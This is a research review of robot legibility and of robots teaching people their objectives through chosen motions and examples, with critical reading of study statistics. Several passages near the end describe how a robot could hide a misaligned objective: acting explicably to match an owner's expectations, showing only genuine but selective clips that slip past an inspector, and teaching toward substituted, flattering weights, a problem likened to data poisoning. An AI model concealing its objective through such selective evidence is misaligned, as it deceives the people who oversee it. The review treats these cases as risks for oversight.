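Dragan's thesis gives the full results. When the cups stood close together, people identified the right one 33 percent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. When the cups were far apart, legible motion made no difference. The time to finish the order did not fall significantly (p = 0.27), because some people who had guessed early hesitated and looked back at the robot to check.

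Participants rated functional motion significantly below predictable and legible motion on every scale, including fluency and trust. Legible motion tended to score higher than predictable motion, but none of those differences was significant, even on the scale for how clear the robot's intention was. With only 18 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Legible motion was the clear favorite when participants had to choose which program was fastest, which was easiest and which they liked most, and 12 of them preferred it. Dragan writes in the introduction to her thesis that users trust a legible robot more, but the participants' ratings support this only in comparison with functional motion.

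The participants' comments show how freely people interpret motion. Some said the predictable motion went toward the wrong cup at first, which it had not done. People also tended to rate the legible motion as the more predictable of the two. Dragan thinks they believed they had expected whatever was easiest to work with. Others saw intentions in the random search. One said that the robot "tricked me", and another that it seemed to have its own agenda. If people see an agenda in random motion, their impression of a robot's goal is weak evidence of its actual objective.

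### When the robot learns its motion

All of these robots computed legible motion from a cost function that a programmer had written. Many newer robots learn to move by imitating examples, often using a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove random noise from example motions. To produce a new motion, the model starts with pure noise and removes it step by step. This process doesn't require a cost function, so researchers need another way to estimate the observer's posterior, the probability an observer gives each goal after seeing part of the motion.

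*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* replaces it with a map. Each object has a bell curve centered on it, highest at the object and falling off with distance:

P(true goal | position) = true goal's curve at that position ÷ sum of all the goals' curves there

The map ignores obstacles and the speed of the hand. For two objects side by side, only the hand's sideways position affects the probability, which keeps rising as the hand swings farther out. Used alone, the map would therefore reward the same ever wider detours as the legibility score. The diffusion model guards against them in a different way, by imitating example curves that the researchers generated within set bounds. They ranked these curves with the map and labeled them from −1 for the most ambiguous to 1 for the most legible. A user can ask for any value in between.

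*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* addresses a different problem: exaggerated motion wastes time when the goal is already obvious. The software draws an ellipse around the region between the robot and its goal. If another object falls inside, the software treats the scene as ambiguous and switches on a small add-on network trained on the most legible fifth of the examples. Otherwise, it switches on one trained on the most efficient fifth. The ellipse is a proxy for testing whether an observer would assign the two goals probabilities that are too similar.

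The results were evaluated only with metrics. In simulation, the adjustable model matched the best earlier method, Legibility Diffuser, on two scores, one of which was computed from the same kind of map used to label the adjustable model's training examples. The switching model was measured by path length and by how far the robot kept from the wrong object, with more weight on early moments. In ambiguous reaching scenes, it kept farther away than an ordinary diffusion model (0.70 against 0.52 on a normalized scale) but not as far as Legibility Diffuser (0.89), and its paths were much more efficient than Legibility Diffuser's. In unambiguous scenes, it did best on a combined score, but that score favors efficiency when the objects are far apart, as the system itself was designed to do.

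The switching model also ran on a physical arm, again without a study of observers. Distance from the wrong object is a crude proxy for what a person would conclude, because with three objects on the table, a hand that avoids one could still be heading for either of the others.

### From a movement to a whole plan

A household task is a sequence of actions, and their order can reveal the robot's goal, just as the shape of a reach can. Persiani and Hellström use existing planning software to make such plans legible in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*. The software reads a task description, written in a standard language called PDDL, that lists the available actions, what each one requires and what it changes.

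Their modeled observer asks how sensible the actions so far would be for each possible goal:

rationality = cost of the cheapest plan ÷ cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions

Suppose a kitchen robot opens a cupboard, and the observer thinks it is either making tea or setting the table. The shortest plan for making tea takes eight actions and includes opening that cupboard, so its rationality is 8/8 = 1. Setting the table takes six actions without opening the cupboard and eight with it, so its rationality is 6/8 = 0.75. Probabilities again grow exponentially, here as exp(rationality ÷ τ), where a lower τ makes the observer favor the more rational goal more strongly. With τ = 0.25 and equal priors, the probability of tea is 0.73.

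To find a legible plan, the software generates up to 200 different plans that reach the true goal. For each plan, it calculates the modeled observer's belief after every step, averages how closely those beliefs match the true goal, and subtracts a penalty for length. It then chooses the plan with the highest score.

A robot and its observer may have different models of the task. Persiani and Hellström describe a scout robot searching a building full of toxic gas while a commander follows it on a map. The robot has detected obstacles that the commander's map doesn't show, so it uses the commander's map to assess how legible a route is and its own map to assess the route's cost. It chooses a route that stays away from the other rooms, even though this means crossing some obstacles.

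In tests on nine standard planning problems, the gains in legibility varied widely. For package delivery with no penalty for length, the most legible plans scored 3.1 times as high as the shortest ones but were 3.2 times as long. Plans for stacking blocks scored 2.4 times as high and were more than six times as long, partly because the robot could raise its score by repeating actions in a loop. With a small penalty, the delivery plans scored 1.4 times as high as the shortest ones and were 1.2 times as long. A larger penalty removed nearly all the gain. The penalty serves a similar purpose to the trust region for arms, and someone still has to choose its size. No people judged the plans, and Persiani and Hellström leave open whether their measure of rationality matches human judgment.

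### Acting as people expect

A sensible route can look strange to a commander whose map is wrong. Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues (2019), who sorted out the overlapping terms in this field, call behavior explicable when it matches what a person expects from her model of the robot. Legible behavior helps her tell one goal from another. A scout's detour around an obstacle may be legible, if it leads away from every room except its goal, but inexplicable to a commander whose map shows an empty corridor. The robot could match her expectations by going straight through, though that would be harder for it, or it could correct her model by telling her about the obstacle.

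The distinction matters for misaligned objectives because explicable behavior can hide them. Suppose the owner of the hasty coffee robot believes that it is careful around laptops. If its software put enough weight on being explicable, the robot would go around the laptop because she expected it to. The laptop would be safe, but she would still be wrong about how much it matters in the robot's objective, and she would find out only if the weight on explicability fell.

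### Showing inability and belief

A robot can also use motion to show people that it is unable to do something. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) had robots look for the motion that was most similar to a successful attempt but still within their physical limits. An arm that can't lift a heavy pot, for example, might grip it and strain upward. In their user study, such motions conveyed what the robot was trying to do and why it was failing, and made people more willing to work with it again.

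In shared control, a person steers an arm with a joystick while the robot guesses which object she wants and helps her reach it. The robot has no goal of its own to reveal, but the person needs to know what it has guessed. *Legible Shared Autonomy* has the robot show this through its motion. At each moment, the software compares how likely a movement would be if the user wanted the guessed object with how likely it would be if she wanted the most easily confused alternative:

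legibility = log P(movement | guessed object) − log P(movement | closest alternative)

It then picks a movement that scores well on this and also brings the arm closer to the guessed object.

Twenty people tried the method in a simulation with two objects close together. Halfway through each attempt, the experimenters paused the program and asked which object it had guessed. With ordinary assistance, people were right 54 percent of the time, which is about chance. A moderate weight on legibility raised this to 96 percent and a high weight to 99 percent. People found the high weight more intuitive than the moderate one, but did not feel that they collaborated any better with it, and some thought it too assertive. In the study with 15 people and a real arm, legible assistance reduced people's steering effort by 27 percent, but each reach took 12 percent longer.

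These results are among the clearest evidence that motion can reveal an internal state of the robot that the user might need to correct. But the researchers did not directly test the case where correction matters most, when the robot is confident and wrong. As the robot becomes more confident and gets closer to the object it has guessed, its software reduces the user's share of control from 60 percent to as little as 20 percent. Legible motion would show the user the mistake sooner, but by then the user would have less control to correct it.

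## A simulated car that chooses which examples of its driving to show

A passenger may know that a self-driving car is about to change lanes but not how. If another car is already in the lane, a car whose objective gives safety far more weight than speed will brake and pull in behind, while one whose objective gives speed more weight may accelerate and cut in ahead. The passenger could learn the car's objective by riding in it, but Huang (2019) points out in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* that this might take hours or even days, because it depends on which situations come up.

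Huang and colleagues tried to shorten this period. Their simulated car picks out traffic situations and shows how it would drive in each, so that someone watching can get a sense of its objective and predict what it will do elsewhere. The approach is a form of algorithmic teaching, which means choosing examples by computing what a modeled learner will conclude from them. The team published the study in 2017 and a longer version in 2019. Huang imagines holding a training session, perhaps in a simulator, before people start using a robot, since informative situations can be impractical to set up on a real road.

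### Why an empty road teaches nothing

A teacher who chooses examples well may need very few. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes a learner who has to find a cutoff between 0 and 1, where numbers below the cutoff have one label and numbers above it have another. To locate the cutoff to within 0.001, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples. A learner who can pick the numbers and ask for their labels needs about 10, because each answer halves the remaining range. A teacher who knows the cutoff needs to show only two examples, one just below it and one just above.

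People can learn little about the simulated car's objective by watching it drive on an empty highway or change into an empty lane, just as they could learn little about the coffee robots' objectives when the table was empty. When another car is in the way, the simulated car has to either leave less distance between them or lose some time, and its choice rules out many of the objectives it might have had.

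Huang illustrates this with a robot on a small grid. The robot earns 10 points for reaching a dark blue square and 1 point for reaching a light blue one, and it loses 10 points for entering a gray square. An observer considers four possible objectives, because either blue square could be the one worth 10 points and gray squares could carry a 10-point penalty or none. If the robot starts next to the dark blue square, it steps onto it and the observer learns nothing about the gray squares. The most informative starting point is the white square closest to the light blue one. From there, the robot ignores the nearby reward and goes around the gray squares to the dark blue square, which shows that it prefers dark blue and avoids gray.

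The robot arms in earlier studies couldn't change what was on the table, so they could make their goals clearer only by exaggerating their reaching motions. The simulated car can instead choose which situations to show, and it drives in each one exactly as its objective requires.

### How the car picks its examples

The car's objective is a weighted sum of five features: closeness to the other car, changes in speed, departure from its initial speed, turning, and distance from its goal. The goal is either to merge into the right lane or to keep driving forward. All five weights are negative, and the researchers chose them so that the car would not be too cautious around other cars.

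The software starts with a prior that treats all sets of weights as equally likely, and represents them with a random sample of candidates. After each example, it updates what the modeled person believes:

P(weights | examples) ∝ P(weights) × P(example 1 | weights) × P(example 2 | weights) × …

The software looks for the examples that maximize P(real weights | examples). The researchers gave it 21,216 traffic situations to choose from, which can form about 10³⁰ different sets of eight. Zhu and colleagues note that even simple teaching problems of this kind are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves them efficiently in every case. The software therefore chooses greedily. It tries each situation, keeps the one that most increases the probability of the real weights, updates the modeled person's belief, and repeats.

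In Huang's general framework, an example earns a reward equal to the increase it causes in the logarithm of that probability. When the rewards are added up, all the intermediate beliefs cancel:

total reward = log P(real weights, after the last example) − log P(real weights, before the first)

So the score depends only on what the person believes after the last example. The legibility score for reaching arms was higher when the motion made the goal clear early, but early clarity isn't needed when the teaching happens in a simulator. A person can hold a wrong belief halfway through the lesson without lowering the score, as long as the remaining examples correct it.

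### Exact and approximate learners

The software also needs a model of how a person judges P(example | weights). In the simplest model, the person is an exact learner, who keeps a candidate objective only if the trajectory on the screen is the best possible one under that objective. The software needed to show this learner only one example. It chose a situation in which every other candidate objective would have produced at least slightly different driving, so the learner could eliminate all of them at once.

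People's inference is noisier, partly because they don't know the car's exact position at every moment. The researchers therefore also modeled approximate learners, who compare the trajectory they see with the one the car would have driven under each candidate objective. The greater the distance between the two, the less plausible the candidate. One kind of approximate learner eliminates every candidate whose distance is above some limit and treats the rest as equally likely. The other eliminates nothing but lowers the probability of each candidate smoothly:

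P(example | weights) ∝ exp(−k × distance)

where k says how sharply the learner reacts to a difference.

The researchers measured distance in three ways. Reward distance is how much less reward the observed trajectory earns under the candidate objective than that objective's best trajectory does. Combined with smooth reweighting, it gives the noisy-rational model. Euclidean distance is how far apart the two trajectories are on the road. Strategy distance is zero if the two trajectories follow the same broad strategy, such as merging ahead of the other car, and infinite if they don't. An infinite distance eliminates a candidate under either kind of update, so the two updates and three distances give five different models instead of six.

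To see how the learners differ, suppose the car's objective is "bold", with a low weight on distance from other cars. The learner also considers a "cautious" objective, with a high weight on that distance, and a "steady" one, which puts most of its weight on keeping a constant speed. The invented numbers below give the average distance, in meters, between the bold car's trajectory and the one it would have driven with each of the other two objectives.

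| Situation | If it were cautious | If it were steady |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 0 | 0 |
| Merging beside another car | 12 | 2 |
| Another car following too closely | 3 | 7 |

Suppose the eliminating learner has a limit of 5 meters and the reweighting learner has k = 0.2. All three learners start by giving each objective a probability of one third.

| Examples shown | P(bold), exact learner | P(bold), eliminating learner | P(bold), reweighting learner |
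|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| One merge | 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| The same merge twice | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| One merge, one close follower | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |

One merge is enough for the exact learner, because 2 meters is as conclusive as 12. The eliminating learner rejects the cautious objective but can't distinguish bold from steady, and seeing the merge again doesn't help. For the reweighting learner, the merge is the best first example, since the close follower alone would give only 0.56. After the merge, the close follower is the better choice, because the remaining doubt is mostly about the steady objective. The software therefore updates the modeled belief before choosing each new example.

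For the elimination limit and k, the researchers tried powers of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ and chose the value that led the software to show the most distinct examples, as long as the probability of the real weights rose by at least 0.1 between the first example and the last. This made the modeled learners slow enough to need several examples, but the researchers didn't estimate the values from human data, so they aren't evidence that people learn at that speed.

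Before testing people, the researchers tested the example sequences on simulated learners. Each learner did best with the examples chosen for its own model. Sequences chosen with Euclidean distance also worked fairly well for the other learners, which is reassuring if nobody knows which model is right. The learner that used exact inference became certain after every sequence, including a random one. The researchers took this as a sign that exact inference is a poor model of people, who probably learn more from some examples than from others.

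### Testing people on new situations

Each of the 21,216 situations had three lanes and one other car. The researchers varied the self-driving car's goal (2 options), the other car's starting distance (16), lane (3) and initial speed (13), and whether and how that car changed speed (17). In most situations, the two cars never affected each other. The informative situations fell into three classes, and in each class the self-driving car could use one of two opposite strategies.

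| Class | One strategy | The opposite strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Merging into an occupied lane | Speed up and merge ahead | Slow down and merge behind |
| Another car in front | Stay behind it | Change lanes and pass |
| Another car close behind | Speed up | Change lanes |

Participants watched the examples one at a time and then faced six new situations, one for each strategy in the table. In each, they picked which of four trajectories best matched the car's driving style and rated from 1 to 7 how well each one matched. The score for a correct choice was the participant's confidence in it, and the score for a wrong choice was the negative of that confidence, so a confident mistake scored lower than a hesitant one. The researchers didn't ask people to write down the weights, which hardly anyone could do, or to drive like the car, which people find hard when its style differs from their own.

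The team recruited 191 people through Mechanical Turk and kept 161, after removing those who could not name the car's two possible goals. One group saw the single example chosen for the exact learner, and the other five groups saw examples chosen for the five approximate learners. The group shown examples chosen for the learner that used Euclidean distance and eliminated candidates did best, scoring significantly higher than the exact learner's group (p = 0.025).

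This result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers picked the best of five approximate models after seeing the scores. A standard correction for five comparisons would require a p-value below 0.01. Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one, even though they showed people more examples. The choice of distance measure had only a marginal effect (p = 0.07), and the two kinds of update had about the same effect. Across all groups, the number of examples had almost no correlation with the scores (r = 0.03), so showing people more examples did not by itself teach them more.

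Euclidean distance may have worked best because viewers are more likely to keep a candidate objective if it would have produced a similar-looking drive than if the observed drive earns a high reward under it. The distance also captures differences within a strategy that change a viewer's impression, such as how close a car comes to another's bumper when merging behind it.

The team then tested whether choosing examples was better than letting people watch whatever situations the car happened to meet. They recruited another 33 people, kept 28, and showed them eight randomly selected situations, as many as any other group had seen. The group shown examples chosen for the best approximate model scored higher, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). The single example chosen for the exact learner seemed to do worse than the random ones, so choosing examples for the wrong model of a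 learner may be worse than choosing them at random.

### When seeing half the picture is worse than seeing nothing

The researchers looked through the scores to find out why their chosen examples hadn't helped more. People did well on a test if they had seen the car use the strategy the test called for. But if they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen neither. Someone who had watched the car merge ahead but never behind tended to conclude that it always merged ahead.

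To measure this, the researchers counted helpful examples for each test. If people had seen the right strategy, the count was the number of times they had seen it. Otherwise, it was minus the number of times they had seen the opposite strategy. For example, after three merges ahead and none behind, the count would be +3 for a test in which the car merges ahead and −3 for one in which it merges behind. With no merges, it would be 0 for both. The count correlated with the scores at 0.83.

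The researchers devised the count after noticing the pattern, so the correlation describes their data rather than testing a prediction. It also uses each group's average score on each test, which hides the variation between individuals. Still, the correlation is much higher for the number of helpful examples (0.83) than for the total number of examples (0.03).

The approximate learners in the worked example could never make this mistake. The trajectory shown is always the best one under the car's real objective, so the distance for that objective is always zero and no other candidate can do better. A true example therefore never weakens a modeled person's belief in the real objective. Real viewers, however, had a worse idea of the car's driving after watching only true examples. Software that relied on the model could report near certainty about the real weights while the passenger confidently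 expected the wrong maneuver.

People may have been doing something other than working out the car's objective, or something in addition to it. Huang suggests that they may compare a new situation with the most similar one they remember. The team also raised the possibility that people first decide which strategy the car uses in a given type of situation, and only then think about the details. The lack of braking in the clips may also have influenced them. If viewers took the clips for ordinary driving, never seeing the car brake would suggest that it rarely does. If they thought somebody had chosen the clips to be informative, they might expect to have seen braking if the car ever did it.

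The remedy was coverage, which means showing at least one example of each kind of behavior the car can adopt. An earlier workshop paper by Huang, Held and colleagues, *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, had already reported that coverage mattered. In the full study, the researchers added a bonus to the quantity that the software maximizes:

score = P(real weights | examples) + bonus × number of strategies shown

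The bonus applies only once no further example would noticeably increase the first term. The software then adds an example of each missing strategy, choosing the one that is most informative according to its learner model.

To test this, the team recruited 63 more people and kept 53. Some saw the best approximate model's examples with coverage, and the others saw eight situations chosen at random, one for each strategy, including two for situations without any interaction. The model's examples with coverage had the highest average score and beat the plain random examples (p = 0.049). Random examples with coverage did not score significantly higher than the plain random ones (p = 0.159). The researchers concluded that people need both coverage and a good learner model. They acknowledged that they had not corrected the first p-value for multiple tests, and almost any correction would push it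 above 0.05. They did not report a comparison between the two groups with coverage, which would have been a better test of whether the model added anything.

They also describe the overall benefit of coverage as marginal, with a p-value of 0.07. But they report an F statistic of 1.82, which would correspond to a p-value of about 0.18. They may have mislabeled a t statistic, since a t of 1.82 would match 0.07. If not, the evidence for coverage is weaker than they state.

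The tests also favored coverage, because they included each of the six strategies once and the groups with coverage had seen all six. A participant could have matched each test to a remembered clip without understanding the trade-offs behind the car's driving. That would be enough for a passenger in familiar situations, but it would not help her anticipate how a car with a misaligned objective might behave in unfamiliar ones, which was the reason for teaching the objective.

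This is a serious problem for any robot that selects its own evidence. Suppose a manufacturer's demonstration shows a car yielding in ten different merges but leaves out the situations in which it cuts in. Every clip is genuine, so an inspector who checked each one against the car's software would find nothing wrong. Yet buyers might predict the car's merging less well than people who had seen no clips. The inspector would have to look for what was missing. A coverage requirement helps, but only if the list of strategies is complete. The researchers' list came from situations with exactly one other car and no pedestrians, so an objective that ignored pedestrians could have passed with full coverage.

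### How human teachers show a task

People also change what they do when they want someone to learn from it. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. Someone who is just making dinner cooks it efficiently and avoids contaminating other food, but when teaching a beginner they might wash their hands conspicuously after touching the raw meat, so that the beginner notices that handwashing matters.

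Their model of showing contains a model of doing. A person who is just doing a task follows the noisy-rational model, and an observer uses Bayes' rule to infer the objective from the path. A person who is showing the task anticipates that inference:

P(path | objective, when showing) ∝ P(objective | path)^α

As α increases, the teacher becomes more likely to choose the path that gives the best evidence for the objective. The car's software does a similar calculation and always takes the best example it finds. But it chooses which situation to show and drives optimally in it, while these teachers, like the reaching arms, change their behavior within a fixed situation.

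In the first experiment, people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the right goal, while others also had to show a partner which one it was and would earn a bonus if the partner did well. The analysis included 59 of the 60 participants, because one had missing data. For each of two goals, the researchers counted how many times out of three a person approached from the side that best distinguished that goal from the others. The average was 1.82 for people showing a partner the goal and 1.05 for people who only had to reach it. Reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway, but people with a partner still preferred a route that made it obvious sooner. They also swerved more on their way to the third goal, a difference the model had not predicted.

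The second experiment was closer to the car study because people had to convey weights. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be either safe or worth −2 points, and participants knew which colors were safe. Some participants just did the task, while others did it knowing that someone would watch them and then apply what they had learned to a different grid. After two exclusions, 58 participants remained. Those just doing the task took efficient routes. Those showing it wandered across several kinds of safe tile, stayed on colored tiles when plain white ones were available, and went back and forth between tiles. On average, they returned to a previously visited tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the others. They did not score measurably lower.

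Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which inferred the weights more accurately from showing than from doing, even though it was not designed to account for teaching. However, the researchers allowed only the goal tile to have a positive weight. Without that restriction, the algorithm might have inferred from someone pacing back and forth on purple tiles that those tiles earn points. They also measured what the algorithm learned, not what a human partner would have learned.

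A teacher's detour can therefore mislead an observer who takes it literally. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* discusses this problem for robots that learn from people. A robot may not know whether a person is trying to teach it, so its designers have to ask which assumption is safer. Similarly, passengers who see a car brake hard behind a truck may not know whether it always does so or is exaggerating to show them something. The simulated car avoids this confusion within each clip because it never exaggerates, but it still chooses which clips to show. A passenger who mistakes them for a typical day's driving will misjudge how often the car does each thing. Showing can also influence more than an observer's view of the task. *Communication in Action*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, describes how someone who adjusts her actions for an audience can affect what the audience believes about the world.

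### What the method takes for granted

The car's software assumes that passengers already know which features matter and only need to learn their weights. Huang considers this the main limitation, and the 2019 version of the study analyzes what happens when the software's model of the learner is wrong. A passenger who doesn't realize that the car is trying to hold its initial speed might attribute a maneuver made for that purpose to impatience. The assumption also limits which errors the examples can expose. If the designers forgot to include cyclists as a feature, none of the candidate objectives accounts for them, so the software has no basis for choosing a situation that would reveal the omission.

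The objective must also be a weighted sum of those features. This hardly limits the designers, because the features can be complicated, but passengers find complicated features harder to recognize from a few clips.

The method also requires the car to drive optimally according to its objective. Huang explains that its trade-offs are consistent across situations only if it does. A car trained by trial and error might be careful when merging but reckless when another car follows too closely, and no single set of weights would explain both. A passenger who had correctly inferred the weights from the merges would then be wrong about how the car drives in other situations.

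Huang hopes illustrative examples can eventually help people verify that a robot's objective is the one they want. The experiments did not test this. Every participant learned the same objective, and the researchers scored how well participants predicted the car's driving but did not measure whether they would have approved of it. A passenger could correctly predict that the car will cut in ahead of others without recognizing this as a mistake in its objective, particularly if she assumes the engineers intended it.

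Finally, someone has to check that the software is trying to teach the car's real weights. Zhu and colleagues point out that teaching a learner and poisoning its training data are the same mathematical problem. A tutor and an attacker both choose data that will lead the learner to a target, and they differ only in whether the target is good for the learner. If someone replaced the car's real weights with more flattering ones, the software would look for the clips that made the false weights most believable.

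Zhu and colleagues call a teacher honest if every example carries its correct label, and lying if the teacher can attach any label. By that standard, the car would still be honest after the substitution, because it would still drive optimally in every clip. Even a well-meaning teacher can have a reason to lie. Suppose a learner has to estimate the slope of a line through zero, and the correct slope is 1. The learner is conservative and shrinks its estimates, so from a single point (x, y) it infers a slope of xy ÷ (x² + 1). The true point (1, 1) would lead it to 0.5, so a teacher who knows the formula shows it the false point (1, 2), and the learner arrives at exactly 1. But if the learner is more conservative than the teacher thinks and adds 2 to x² instead of 1, the false point leads it to 0.67, which is still wrong.

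## Grid-world robots that teach by demonstration and test

The software in the driving study never checked what viewers had concluded, and some viewers got worse at predicting the car's driving after watching it. A schoolteacher would have noticed this by asking a few questions. Michael Lee, Henny Admoni and Reid Simmons at Carnegie Mellon University have tried to bring such classroom methods to robots that teach people their objectives.

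The robots are simple figures that move one square at a time on a small grid. In the main example, a robot delivers a package. Each step lowers the robot's reward, and so does crossing mud, so it goes around a muddy square if the detour is short and drives through if the detour is long. After watching some examples, people steer the robot through new grids along the path they think it would take.

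### How a detour rules out weights

Suppose each step has a weight of −1 and each muddy square has a weight of −3. The direct path to the destination takes 6 steps and crosses one muddy square, for a reward of −9. The way around takes 8 steps, for a reward of −8, so the robot goes around. Someone who doesn't know the weights can infer from this that the penalty for a muddy square is at least as large as the penalty for two steps, since otherwise the direct path would have been better.

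On another grid, the way around takes 10 steps and would earn −10, so the robot drives through the mud for −9. This shows that the penalty for mud is no more than the penalty for four steps.

| Path the robot took | Path it rejected | What the weights must satisfy | Cost of mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps, no mud | 6 steps, 1 mud | 2 × step weight − mud weight ≥ 0 | at least 2 steps |
| 6 steps, 1 mud | 10 steps, no mud | mud weight − 4 × step weight ≥ 0 | at most 4 steps |

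Both conditions come from the same formula:

sum of weight × (count on the path taken − count on the path rejected) ≥ 0

The counts are the number of times each feature occurs along a path. On a graph with the step weight on one axis and the mud weight on the other, each condition rules out everything on one side of a straight line through zero. With more features, the line becomes a plane or its equivalent in higher dimensions, and the part that remains is called a half-space. A demonstration's behavior equivalence class is the set of all weights under which the demonstrated path is the best one. Two demonstrations leave only the weights that belong to both classes, which here are those that make the penalty for mud between two and four times the penalty for a step.

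The demonstrations can reveal only the ratios between the weights, because multiplying every weight by ten would not change the robot's choices. The researchers therefore scale the weights so that, with three features, every possible objective is a point on the surface of a sphere. Each demonstration rules out the objectives on part of the surface, and the smaller the remaining area, the more a perfect reasoner would have learned.

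That reasoner still could not predict every path. If the direct path crosses three muddy squares and the way around takes eight extra steps, the robot goes around, because its objective penalizes the mud as much as nine steps. But someone who thinks the penalty is two and a half steps per square, which fits both demonstrations, would expect it to drive through.

### The smallest set of examples

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to find a very small set of demonstrations that teaches everything the robot's behavior can reveal. Their software lists the half-spaces, or conditions, that follow from the robot's whole policy and removes the redundant ones. For example, if mud is at least as bad as two steps, the condition that it is at least as bad as one step is redundant. The software then repeatedly picks the demonstration that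 establishes the most conditions not yet covered, until it has covered them all.

An earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes estimated the remaining volume of possible weights by testing random points. Brown and Niekum compared it with the new method on 20 random grids with eight features, using demonstrations of a single move each. With ten million random points, the older method took almost three hours and stopped after an average of 8 moves. A software learner that had seen those moves chose a wrong action in 19 percent of squares. The new method took about a second and selected 17 moves, after which the learner was wrong in fewer than 1 percent. *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* points out that both methods require the teacher to know the real objective and how the learner reasons.

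People did not benefit from such efficient teaching. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave 54 people two or three demonstrations in each of three grid games. One group saw the sets that Brown and Niekum's method selected, and two other groups saw the same number of less informative examples. In the tests that followed, an answer counted as correct only if it earned the highest possible reward. The group that saw the most informative sets got 61 percent right, compared with 65 and 67 percent in the other two groups. These differences were not significant. People also tended to rate the most informative demonstrations as the least informative.

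A second experiment with 108 people used five demonstrations per game. Some participants saw them in order of increasing difficulty, and others saw them in reverse. The order made almost no difference. Participants who saw only difficult examples did better on difficult tests, getting 46 percent correct, compared with 34 percent for those who saw the difficulty increase gradually. The researchers suspected that some people were copying the demonstrations, since the difficult examples looked more like the difficult tests.

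The appearance of the examples did affect how well people learned. People got 45 percent of the difficult tests right when the software kept the grids uncluttered and similar from one example to the next, so that a single new patch of mud stood out as the reason for a new path. A comparison group got 31 percent right, but the software had made that group's examples as cluttered and dissimilar as it could, so the difference probably overstates the benefit over ordinary examples.

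### Choosing the path people don't expect

The researchers thought the rejected paths were part of the problem. To calculate what a demonstration teaches, the software compared the robot's path with others that take one different action and then continue as well as possible. No one would expect some of these paths, such as one that avoids the mud at first and drives through it later.

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) instead compares the robot's path with the one the learner would expect. Someone who has seen the robot take a two-step detour around mud knows that mud carries a penalty but not how large it is, so she may expect the robot to take a four-step detour as well. She learns otherwise if a demonstration shows it driving through the mud. The software draws several sets of weights from its model of her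 beliefs and works out which path each set would produce on every available grid. It then shows the demonstration that would rule out the largest share of what she might still believe.

The same idea gives a measure of how hard a test is. A test is easy if most of the weights the learner might still believe in lead to the correct path, and hard if few do.

The experiment had 216 participants, four of whom the researchers excluded for exceptionally poor performance. Everyone learned three games from five to seven demonstrations each and took six tests per game. The new method raised scores on hard tests from 37 percent with the older method to 44 percent, but lowered scores on easy tests from 90 to 83 percent. Overall scores did not differ significantly. People taught with the new method also reported more mental effort and replayed the demonstrations more often, which makes sense if each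 demonstration contradicted what they expected.

Nearly all of the new method's loss on easy tests came from people who learned about all the features at once. The other half of the participants learned the features in stages. In the delivery game, for instance, they could learn about mud and steps first, then about a recharging station and steps, and then about all three together. Among people taught with the new method, those who learned in stages got 91 percent of the easy tests right, about the same as people taught with the old method, while those who learned everything at once got 75 percent. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected. These scores fit that explanation, but the group without stages also saw somewhat different examples in two games, to keep the number of demonstrations equal. Staging the features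 had no significant effect on its own.

### Testing the learner along the way

All of these lessons were fixed in advance. A learner who misunderstood the first demonstration still got the second, which the software had chosen on the assumption that she understood the first. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) added tests during the lesson and used the answers to correct the software's estimate of what the learner believed.

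This required a different model of the learner, because strict elimination fails when the evidence conflicts. Suppose the learner has seen both demonstrations in the table, so the model keeps only weights that make mud as bad as two to four extra steps. In a test, she then sends the robot straight through mud that it could have avoided with two extra steps. Her answer implies that mud is no worse than two extra steps, and almost none of the remaining weights fit that.

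The new model is a particle filter, which represents her beliefs as a cloud of candidate objectives, each with its own importance. A demonstration or a wrong answer again defines a half-space. Candidates inside it all gain equally, but those outside survive with an importance that falls exponentially with their distance from the boundary:

importance outside the half-space ∝ exp(−k × distance from the boundary)

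After the wrong answer, candidates that penalize mud by just over two steps lose little probability and those that penalize it by about four lose more, so the estimate shifts toward a lower penalty. The software occasionally replaces unlikely candidates with new ones close to the likely ones, whereas the driving study kept the same candidates throughout. If an answer conflicts with nearly all the candidates, the software resets the whole set.

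A lesson covers a few related conditions, such as the lower and upper limits on the penalty for crossing mud. The robot demonstrates them, and the learner then takes a test on a grid that looks different from the examples and contains distracting clutter. If she gets it wrong, she sees the correct path beside her own, followed by a simpler demonstration of the point she missed and another test. If she fails that too, she gets more tests and corrections until she gets one right and can move on to the next lesson.

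The researchers compared this full version with two simpler ones. One only showed demonstrations, and the other added a test and a correction after each lesson but no further help. They recruited 206 people and excluded two, leaving 68 in each group. Everyone learned the delivery game and a harder one in which the robot can fetch a skateboard to reduce the penalty for each step, which helps only if the skateboard is near enough and the destination far enough away. To keep the amount of teaching equal, each version had the same median number of demonstrations and tests, 11 for the delivery game and 22 for the skateboard game.

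The main measure was regret, the reward lost by a person's path compared with the best one.

| | Demonstrations only | With tests and corrections | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average regret, both games | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Average regret, skateboard game | 0.62 | not reported | 0.33 |

The full version led to 43 percent lower regret than demonstrations alone (p = 0.027). The middle version did not differ significantly from either. Most of the benefit came from the skateboard game, and the researchers suggest that this kind of teaching helps more when the material is harder.

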